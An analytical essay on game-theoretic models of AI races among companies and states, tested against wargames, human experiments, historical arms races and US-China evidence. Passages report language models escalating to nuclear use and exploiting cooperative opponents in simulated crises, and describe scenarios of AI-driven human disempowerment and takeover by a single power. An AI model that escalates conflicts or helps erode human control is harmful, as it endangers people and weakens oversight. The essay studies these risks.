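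If the prize is remote, income from each round matters more. With b = 4, c = 1 and a 10% risk of disaster, two unsafe developers earn an average of 1.8 each per round, and two safe ones earn 1. If a regulator has a 60% chance in each round of catching unsafe developers, who then lose that round's income, safe development spreads and everyone earns 1 instead of 1.8. A company that sells ordinary AI products may be in a long race while its government believes it is in a short one.

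With N developers, the threshold above which safety spreads by itself in a short race becomes

1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

With s = 1.5, the upper threshold rises from 78% for two developers to 88% for three and 94% for five, while the lower threshold stays at 33%. One unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. Adding teams usually raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model too. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models play a related game with three to five companies and found no consistent effect of adding competitors. This is weak evidence, because some models that could recall the rules still lost track of the race.

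The thresholds also depend on the assumption that the winner takes everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that most existing models focus on this case, although several AI systems might coexist. In the example with a 60% risk, safety would be the better choice against either kind of rival if the slower developer kept 40% of the prize.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager object that the evolutionary approach replaces strategic choice with natural selection. Selection requires many races, with losers surviving to copy the winners, but a race to superintelligence might happen only once, among half a dozen developers. The evolutionary model is therefore more useful for understanding how safety habits spread through an industry than for predicting how that race would go.

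### Unequal and networked developers

In Han and colleagues' model, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on a network, where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, the results barely change. If a few developers have far more connections than the rest, unsafe development becomes less common in a short race.

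In a short race, hubs (developers with many connections) tend to choose safety, and their neighbours copy them because they look successful. Hubs look successful partly because they take part in more races and the model adds up their winnings. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's winnings by its number of neighbours, most of the improvement in safety disappears. The improvement therefore depends largely on well-connected developers also being richer, which is plausible for AI companies.

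Cimpeanu and colleagues also make some hubs stay safe whatever their neighbours do. A small minority of these can shift much of the population towards safety. In a long race, making the largest hub permanently safe was usually enough to convert everyone, even when the developers would have earned more by being unsafe. There are too few frontier AI developers for this result to apply directly. A closer match might be a large cloud provider or customer that requires the same precautions from every company it deals with.

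Developers can also differ in speed. Suppose the leader can complete 1.6 steps per round safely, and the laggard can complete 1 safely or 1.5 unsafely. The leader can then win safely, because the laggard can't catch up even by being unsafe. If the leader's safe speed is only 1.4, the laggard can win by being unsafe, which puts pressure on the leader to be unsafe too.

### Free riding on restraint

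Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be rational less often when there are more players. Tan says the shared harm still cancels out of each pair's decision, however many states are racing. Neither works through a full model, but simple arithmetic supports their pessimism. Suppose a single racer makes restraint pointless for everyone else, and a state will hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that no rival will race. With one rival, it needs to be 80% sure of that rival. With two rivals that decide independently, it needs to be 89% sure of each, and with five, 96%.

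More players can also turn a race that benefits every power into one that hurts them all. In a version of Conitzer's example, each power gains 1 by racing and causes an expected harm of 0.3 to every power, including itself. If all of them race, each gets 0.4 when there are two powers but −0.5 when there are five, compared with 0 if none race. In both cases, racing improves a power's own payoff by 0.7, whatever the others do.

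Four of the five would gain by holding back together even if the fifth raced. They would get −0.3 each instead of −0.5, and the fifth would get 0.7. But a member that left while the other three kept holding back would get 0.4. The four can prevent this by agreeing that the deal ends if anyone leaves, since a member that left would then get −0.5. This threat is credible because the three remaining members would do worse by holding back (−0.6 each) than by racing.

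The four could also pay the fifth to join. If each pays 0.2, the fifth gets 0.8 instead of 0.7 and the others get −0.2 instead of −0.3. But every power would rather be the one paid, so each has a reason to threaten to race.

### Companies racing inside a state

A state in an AI race usually contains several companies racing each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing exercises in which some races were purely between companies, some were between state-backed companies, and some were directly between states. States commonly raced through their companies.

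The economist Li Gan models the domestic race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The laboratories compete for a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins them all. Each therefore gains from being early but ignores most of the danger it adds. Gan assumes that three laboratories racing at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the top experts in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe during that time.

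With the same settings, the risk is 53% for two laboratories and 81% for four, even though the model assumes that splitting the industry adds danger only by changing the pace. A common speed limit, chosen to maximize the laboratories' joint payoff, would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. The 75% is an assumption, so these figures illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts.

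Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who might not allow a delay of more than four years. If the country is 12 months ahead of them, the best common limit that delays it by no more than 12 months reduces the risk to 47%. Without a common limit, the laboratories race one another and the country's lead adds no safety. A laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common limit would, because its competitors slow down only partly.

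The foreign race can also prevent a government from setting such a limit. According to an article on the legal-affairs site Lawfare, American politicians often cite competition with China as a reason to regulate AI companies lightly. In May 2025, for example, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". The domestic race in turn makes the country's AI look more threatening abroad.

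A government could instead encourage companies to merge. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed, so a merger can reduce the danger. But it would also create a company with more power over the government. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He also describes a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons in which the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk even while the company's Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran.

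A model with two unified states leaves out this dependence. A government may be unable to direct how a company races, or to make all its companies stop. In negotiations, it can promise only the restraint it can impose at home.

### Balancing against a leader

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), a test of language models' diplomatic preferences, summarizes several ways weaker states can respond to a rising power. They can balance against it by building up their own strength or forming alliances, bandwagon by joining it, or pass the buck by leaving others to resist it.

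Suppose a leader has a strength of 5 and two weaker powers, A and B, have 3 each. In a conflict, the stronger side wins and takes over the loser's resources. If the leader attacks A while B stays out, the leader wins and its strength rises to 8, so B could not resist it later. B should therefore help A, since together they have 6. The leader can foresee this, so it doesn't attack, although it would beat either of them alone.

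This protection can end suddenly, because a leader whose strength rises from 5.9 to 6.1 becomes able to beat the coalition and then dominate everyone. If the leader's strength grows by 10% a month and the others' by 5%, it overtakes their combined strength after about four months. A and B would have that long to decide whether to attack, which is the problem of preventive war with two declining states instead of one.

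Weaker powers can't always match the leader by combining their strengths. Two states can pool their missiles, chips or markets, but pooling two mediocre AI models doesn't produce an excellent one. To match the leader's model, the weaker powers might have to merge their AI projects, and each would then worry about who controlled the result.

Even a coalition that would win may not form. Suppose independence is worth 10 to each of two weaker powers, and joining the coalition reduces a power's payoff by 2. If both join, each gets 8. A power that joins alone gets −2, and one that stays out gets 0. This is a coordination game, in which each should join if it thinks the other is more than 20% likely to join.

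If a third weaker power, C, also has a strength of 3, any two of the three weaker powers can stop the leader. If A and B join the coalition, C gets 10 by staying out and only 8 by joining, so each of the three would prefer to stay out while the other two join. In one equilibrium, each joins with a probability of 89%, and the coalition fails about 4% of the time because fewer than two join. A and B might have been more reliable without C, when both knew they were needed.

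The leader can try to divide the coalition by promising to leave B independent if B abandons A. This promise has the usual commitment problem, so B should refuse unless it has some other protection. A secure nuclear arsenal would help protect B, but it would also give B less reason to support A.

According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing-cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. A coalition of every other country would have only a third as much computing performance as the United States. It would have to rely on other strengths, including anything the United States could not easily replace.

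### Chip suppliers and late entrants

A small state can have a lot of influence if every AI power needs something that only it can supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Either the Netherlands or Taiwan could slow a great power's AI programme by refusing to supply it, even though neither could defeat that power.

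Such a refusal cuts off new chips, but the state under embargo can keep using the ones it has. If the efficiency of AI algorithms triples every year, that state can do three times as much with its old chips after a year. A rival that also triples its stock of chips can do nine times as much. The embargoed state therefore keeps advancing but falls behind its rival. The embargo also gives it a strong reason to develop its own equipment or take control of the supplier.

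Suppliers in turn depend on great powers for protection, parts and customers. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Supplier states may therefore act as members of one bloc rather than staying neutral. But if the main AI powers agreed on a limit, suppliers could help enforce it by reporting and restricting deliveries to everyone.

Any limit would have to work even as new competitors appear. If efficiency triples every year and costs fall in proportion, a project that costs $10 billion today would cost about $370 million in three years. A pause by the leading powers also gives others time to catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, even if the leader has paused. It adds no risk until then, because risk in the model depends only on the most advanced system. After that, the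 agreement has another member that could break it.

Segal doubts that many states will catch up. Middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union may fall further behind if frontier AI keeps requiring huge amounts of computing power and energy, and if AI speeds up its own development. The British think tank Chatham House argues that recent trends, including a boom in military and dual-use technology, could make the AI industry more multipolar. Both could be right, since many countries might build useful AI products while only two could build a system that gives a decisive strategic advantage.

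### Would a world of several AI powers last?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers what would happen if several powers had advanced AI and competition continued. Owners could copy digital workers at will, so wages would fall toward the cost of running another copy. Most people could no longer live on wages and would depend on capital or welfare. Bostrom compares them to horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Unlike horses, people own property and make laws, but they would have to keep those rights.

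Bostrom also expects pressures that could later turn such a world into a singleton. A second technological breakthrough might give one power the decisive advantage that the first did not. Large groups of AI copies with the same goals might outcompete organisations whose members have conflicting interests. The powers might also unite by treaty to avoid the cost of arming against one another, especially if AI made the treaty easier to enforce.

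If a singleton could prevent its own overthrow, one of these routes would have to succeed only once to end the multipolar world permanently. If the chance of that is 1% each year, a multipolar world has a 37% chance of lasting a century. But if the chance starts at 1% and falls by a tenth of its value every year, the multipolar world has about a 90% chance of lasting indefinitely. Its survival therefore depends on whether the powers learn to protect themselves faster than new ways of dominating them appear.

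A multipolar world could also go wrong without anyone taking it over. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies that replace their workers and managers with AI until they mostly trade with one another, too fast for people to follow. They gradually use up resources people need to survive, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. No company intends this, and any that held back would lose business to the others. Critch calls this an agent-agnostic process, because replacing any particular company would hardly change the result.

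If each AI faithfully served its owner, the owners would want to stop well before the oxygen ran out, and their AIs could help them negotiate. Critch's story therefore requires either AIs that don't serve their owners well or an obstacle to bargaining, such as promises that nobody can enforce. The race models include many such obstacles.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more broadly that economies, governments and cultures will have less reason to serve human interests if AI takes over people's roles in them, even if no AI ever rebels. These institutions serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. The paper also argues that losing human influence in one area can weaken it in another, because whoever gains economic power can use it to influence laws and public opinion.

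Because the process is gradual, voters would have time to notice it and pass laws to protect human incomes and control. But competition could make those laws a disadvantage. If keeping people in charge reduced a country's annual growth from 5% to 4%, a rival that started at the same size and kept growing at 5% would have an economy 1.6 times as large after 50 years. If the reduction were from 20% to 15%, the rival's economy would be more than eight times as large. A single world authority would not face that competition, but it might not need people's work either.

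### Attack and defence

Several powers can coexist more easily if defending is easier than attacking. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) argues that in some kinds of conflict, including land invasions and cyberattacks, more investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. The paper calls this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

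Suppose a program has 100 security flaws. The attacker and the defender search for them independently, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. An attack succeeds if the attacker knows at least one flaw that the defender has missed.

| Each side's chance of finding any given flaw | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 10% |
| **1%** | 63% |
| **50%** | almost 100% |
| **99%** | 63% |
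| **99.9%** | 10% |

At first, better searching mostly helps the attacker find flaws that the defender hasn't found. Eventually the defender finds nearly all of them. If AI makes searching easy for both sides, the world could go through a dangerous period and end up safer.

The number of attackers matters much more at the start of this process than at the end. When each side has a 0.1% chance of finding any given flaw, going from one attacker to ten independent ones raises the chance of a successful attack from 10% to 63%. When each side has a 99.9% chance, ten attackers are hardly more dangerous than one, because they all depend on the few flaws the defender has missed. A world of many AI powers could therefore be unstable at first and more stable later.

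The example assumes that the defender has tools as good as the attacker's and fixes flaws immediately without creating new ones. A power that is far behind could remain vulnerable indefinitely. Other weapons may never reach the defensive phase. An attacker needs only a few nuclear warheads to get through, and someone releasing an engineered virus can choose one that has no vaccine.

### A balance of power or a single authority?

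Much of the case for several powers rests on Bostrom's point that other states can limit the damage when one goes bad. AI strengthens this argument because a world government with obedient machines might not need the soldiers, police and officials whom past tyrants relied on and who could refuse orders. Its own people might then be unable to remove it.

Supporters of a single authority can reply that a balance of power leaves everyone at risk from the least careful power, and that a war between any two could destroy the rest. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that if some future technology made mass destruction easy, civilization would probably be destroyed unless it had far stronger policing and global governance than it has today. An authority that could stop dangerous projects everywhere would remove the need to complete them before rivals do.

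The choice between a balance of power and a single authority depends partly on how long each risk lasts. Suppose a balance of power has a 0.2% chance each year of ending in catastrophe, while a single authority has a 30% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny and is otherwise safe. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the balance of power is safer over periods of up to about 180 years, and the single authority is safer over longer ones. If treaties and better defences cut the yearly risk to 0.05%, the threshold rises to about 700 years. Waiting also has some value, because the powers could still agree to form a single authority later, but a tyranny's rulers would probably not agree to dissolve it once they controlled the world.

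How the authority is created also matters. A state that tried to create one by force would risk sabotage and nuclear war, and the rest of the world would have little say in the authority's rules. A treaty could set those rules in advance and limit the authority to a few dangers, such as the largest AI training runs, as the Baruch Plan would have done for atomic energy. It could also divide control, for example by requiring three of five powers to approve any use of force. No single power could then take over the authority, but three of them could still use it against the other two.

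## Do real actors behave as the models say?

The race models assume that governments and companies have certain payoffs and respond to them rationally, but they can't show that either assumption is true. Nobody has seen an AI race from start to finish, so the evidence comes from role-playing games, experiments, older arms races and what the United States and China are doing now.

### Role-playing an AI race

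The longest record comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which two teams play governments and two play technology companies. The teams compete to build "radically transformative AI", which is roughly AGI. Each turn represents two years, and the teams choose policies and research projects without seeing the others' choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* collects what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

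Most of these games went as the pessimistic models predict. When research was public, the companies almost always raced, and in a large minority of games the states raced each other directly. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or build the AI jointly, and usually at least one party broke the agreement. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. No team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

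The games fit less well with the assumption that one player wins everything, because several teams often finished on the last turn. Occasionally, a team gained a decisive strategic advantage through hacking before anyone had built the most advanced AI.

The facilitators give these frequencies in words, and they filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. The phrase "usually at least one defection" can also make players sound less trustworthy than they were. If four parties sign an agreement and each has an 80% chance of keeping it, at least one will break it 59% of the time. The facilitators also asked each party in secret whether it wanted to defect, which may have led some players to consider it. Near the end of a session, players also have no turns left to punish a cheater.

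The facilitators' judgement shaped the results at every stage. They designed the game, decided whether the players' improvised actions succeeded, and interpreted what happened. In their design, companies get ahead of governments unless governments act early, so the finding that governments fall behind is partly built into the game. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and rolled dice to decide whether a finished system was safe. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris where the American team blocked chip exports to China. The moderator, not the players, decided that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

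The players were unusual too. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. Most sessions were in Britain or the United States, and none of the listed venues was in China. The facilitators report that players representing China usually took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States, but this mostly reflects how Western players imagine China.

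RAND runs shorter exercises called "Day After AGI". Girven counts 52 two-hour sessions, drawn from nine crisis scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario with two crash programmes, one Chinese and one by an American company that wants government support. Players discuss the crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor, so the exercise shows how people might advise Washington, but it can't show how two governments would react to each other.

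Both sets of games are evidence about what informed people expect a rival to do, which corresponds to the probability *q* in the discussion of Tan's model. They provide little evidence about payoffs, because players do not suffer the consequences of a catastrophe in the game.

### People in a simple race

Experiments are less realistic but allow more control. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people recruited online played companies in two-player races. Unsafe development moved a company 1.5 steps per round instead of 1, but a winner that had used it could lose everything. For a player who was unsafe in every round, the chance of that loss was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

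Before running the experiment, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han registered their predictions that people would be more careful when the danger was greater, and that people with more appetite for risk would be less careful. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose unsafe development about equally often at 60% and 90% danger. In a simplified version of the game, by contrast, starting unsafe can be part of an equilibrium at 60%, but at 90% the only equilibrium strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival.

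Players did respond to each other's choices. Among those who were level with their rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafely. This resembles the conditional strategies that sustain cooperation in repeated games, but here it also spread unsafe behaviour.

The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, being behind was associated with more unsafe choices, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. For players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way. Fernández Domingos and Han found all these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so the patterns need to be checked with new participants.

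Only the unsafe player's own winnings were at risk in the experiment, so it doesn't test a shared catastrophe. A version in which one company's accident wiped out both players' earnings would directly test Tan's claim that the size of a shared harm doesn't affect the decision. The results also come from members of the public, 44% of them South African, playing for small sums.

### Language models in a crisis

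Language models can play through simulated crises that would take too long with people, and defence ministries are already exploring how AI might assist their decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, the model on each side announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could be different. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

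At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When a model put its nuclear forces on alert or went further, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. A losing model might reduce its violence, but no model used any of the eight options for making concessions.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other two models and won six of eight with a deadline. Its typical peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to somewhere between a threat of strategic nuclear attack and the attack itself. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which restraint collapses when the players know which round is the last. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, such as a dispute over resources or the survival of a regime, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of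 the story.

The simulation also included accidents. With a small probability, it replaced a model's action with a more violent one and notified only that model. GPT-5.2 started all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of these accidents. Gemini did so once by choice.

These figures are not forecasts of what governments would do. The prompts described one leader as tolerant of risk and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. When the models reasoned that they had to act before the opportunity passed, they were partly repeating their instructions. Every game also had a winner. Unlike a real leader, a model that treats losing the game as no better than nuclear war has nothing to lose from a desperate gamble, which puts it in the same position as Armstrong and colleagues' most hostile teams.

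Small changes in wording can also alter what language models do, even when the payoffs stay the same. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a country with a nuclear monopoly against one that could not retaliate. Launching was always the winning move, and only the language of the prompt varied. The models were less willing to launch when prompted in Japanese. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) put eight recent models into a dispute over Greenland. All of them escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, and Chinese-trained models behaved differently from Western ones. Standard race models do not account for these effects.

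Behavior also depends on which model is playing. Payne describes an earlier study, published in 2025, of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. With the same payoffs, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when opponents exploited them, while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents.

Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether AI models are more aggressive than people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which all five models tested tended to escalate, and a 2025 study with similar results for twelve newer ones. Another 2024 study, which Payne summarises, found models significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. But in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a team of people was more aggressive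 over Taiwan than an AI team. China backed down when it faced the people but invaded when it faced the AI. Each team played only one game, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

If governments come to rely on such systems for advice, these studies will be relevant to how likely a crisis is to escalate. They are poor evidence about the winner's advantage or how much harm a state would accept.

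### Did past arms races end in war?

Historical evidence at least comes from real governments with real stakes. In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

The gap shrank when other researchers recounted the cases. Wallace had treated each pair of countries that fought in a world war as a separate case, so a few large wars supplied many of his examples. In a 1983 study, Paul Diehl combined such cases and measured arms races differently. He found that only a quarter of disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and that about three-quarters of the wars did not follow one.

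Later studies mostly support a link between arms races and war, though a weaker one than Wallace found. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) found that build-ups made disputes more likely to escalate, but her later work did not find this for the years after 1945. Nuclear weapons may be the reason. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), by Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison, looked at arms races between rivals, including those that led to no dispute, and still found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely.

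None of this proves that arms races cause wars. A country that expects a war buys weapons, and the war may then come for the reasons it expected. The studies also measure soldiers, ships and military budgets, which change a balance of power gradually, while in the bargaining model of preventive war the danger comes from a large and sudden shift. The statistics are therefore some evidence about the risk of war between great powers, which is one part of RAND's *c*, but only for races much slower than the one AI might bring.

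### The German bomb and the missile gap

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build an atomic bomb. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany had a uranium programme, but in 1942 its army gave up on producing a bomb in time to affect the war, and the research continued on a small scale. In November 1944 the Allied intelligence mission Alsos found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved.

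The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that there was no German bomb to beat, but nearly everyone else stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The fear of a German bomb had been reasonable in 1942, when nobody could rule one out. But the project continued after that fear was gone, because by then the United States had other uses for the weapon, against Japan and in its dealings with the Soviet Union.

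The "missile gap", the false belief behind the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, began with a similar mistake. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could perhaps have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961, or 1962 at the latest. It turned out to have four in 1961. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the lack of missiles in the pictures did not disprove Soviet boasts.

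Domestic interests also shaped the estimates. The US Air Force, which wanted money for missiles, gave the highest figures for the Soviet arsenal, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave lower ones. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. A model that treats each state as a single actor would represent the gap as a mistaken belief about the rival, leaving out that some of the people who spread the belief stood to gain from it.

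Both cases show that a state can race hard against a rival that is far behind or has dropped out, but not how often this happens. American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb, expecting it years later than it came. People also remember the false alarms that led to huge weapons programmes better than those that led to nothing.

### Are the United States and China racing for superintelligence?

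Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* similarly argues that American companies promoted the story of an AI race with China because it helped them win contracts and avoid regulation. The article draws on a forthcoming paper by its author with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell.

According to a *New Yorker* report that the article cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign warning that a California bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, including to argue for looser copyright rules.

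Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China can't catch up, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

Companies amplified American fears of losing an AI race, but they were not the only source of those fears, and a claim that benefits a company can still be true. The fears date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Some of the officials behind the American chip controls of 2022 had backgrounds in research on national security or existential risk, and they believed that the first country to reach AGI might gain lasting dominance.

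What the two countries are doing is better evidence than who benefits from the story. Transformer supplies most of this comparison:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Official plans** | The AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI | The AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says China will "explore" paths to general AI |
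| **Money** | Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and companies are spending hundreds of billions on data centres | The AI company Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including from its stock-market listing |
| **Statements by companies** | OpenAI and Anthropic warn against letting China lead | The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI |
| **Control of computing power** | In the hands of competing companies | No concerted government effort to centralise it |

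The American government has not always meant a race to superintelligence when it spoke of an AI race. Early in Trump's second term, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent, and his colleague David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. That is a contest for market share, and winning it would bring much less than a decisive strategic advantage. By September 2026, however, the president was signing an accord on "Super Intelligence" and declaring that whoever wins AI wins.

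Others think the contest for AGI is real or soon will be. Perry World House expects the race between the United States and China to intensify. CNAS, in *Superpowers and AGI*, wants the United States to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. These precautions are sensible if China is racing, but they might give it a reason to start if it is not.

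The absence of AGI from China's public plans is weak evidence by itself, because a government that was secretly racing would have good reason not to mention it. A huge concentration of chips is harder to conceal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the Chinese state is racing for superintelligence. The analyst estimates a 60% chance that public plans would omit AGI if the state were racing, and a 90% chance if it weren't. The corresponding chances of seeing no centralised computing power are 30% and 95%. If the two signs are independent, seeing both lowers the analyst's estimate to about 8%. Most of the drop comes from the lack of centralised computing power, which suggests that intelligence agencies should look for large concentrations of chips.

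The evidence so far favours a modest version of Ó hÉigeartaigh and co-authors' claim. American companies are racing one another towards AGI, some Chinese companies would like to join them, and the two governments compete over AI in general. There is no public sign of a Chinese state project to reach superintelligence first.

However, China may be holding back because it lacks the means to race. Kwan Yee Ng of the consultancy Concordia AI says that betting everything on scaling would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. For now, China's behaviour would look the same whether it was unwilling to race or unable to. Loosening the chip controls would help to distinguish the two, but it would be risky.

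Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. That could happen in a coordination game, but in a prisoner's dilemma both sides would race whether or not they believed the story.

### What nobody has measured

The quantities that decide which game the two powers are playing are the ones with the least evidence:

| Quantity in the models | Closest evidence | What is missing |
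|---|---|---|
| **Winner's advantage** | Slogans, budgets and official plans | What a government would give up to finish first |
| **Shared harm compared with defeat** | Expert surveys of the risk | How leaders weigh a catastrophe against a rival's victory |
| **Chance that a rival holds back** | Role-playing games and reciprocity in the experiment | How either country would respond if the other really slowed down |
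| **Role of luck in who wins** | Almost none | How often the better-equipped project loses |

The third quantity can't be inferred from current behaviour. The models require an estimate of what China would do if America stopped racing, but China's actions today are a response to an America that is racing.

The second might be the easiest to estimate, by asking officials in both countries how large a risk of catastrophe they would accept to turn a certain loss in the race into a win, provided no catastrophe occurred. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with two equal states and the settings used earlier, officials who would accept more than about 38% are in a race that neither side will leave. Those who would accept between 10% and 38% are in a coordination game, and those who would accept less than 10% should hold back whatever the rival does. Officials might not answer honestly, especially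 if they thought the other side would see the results.
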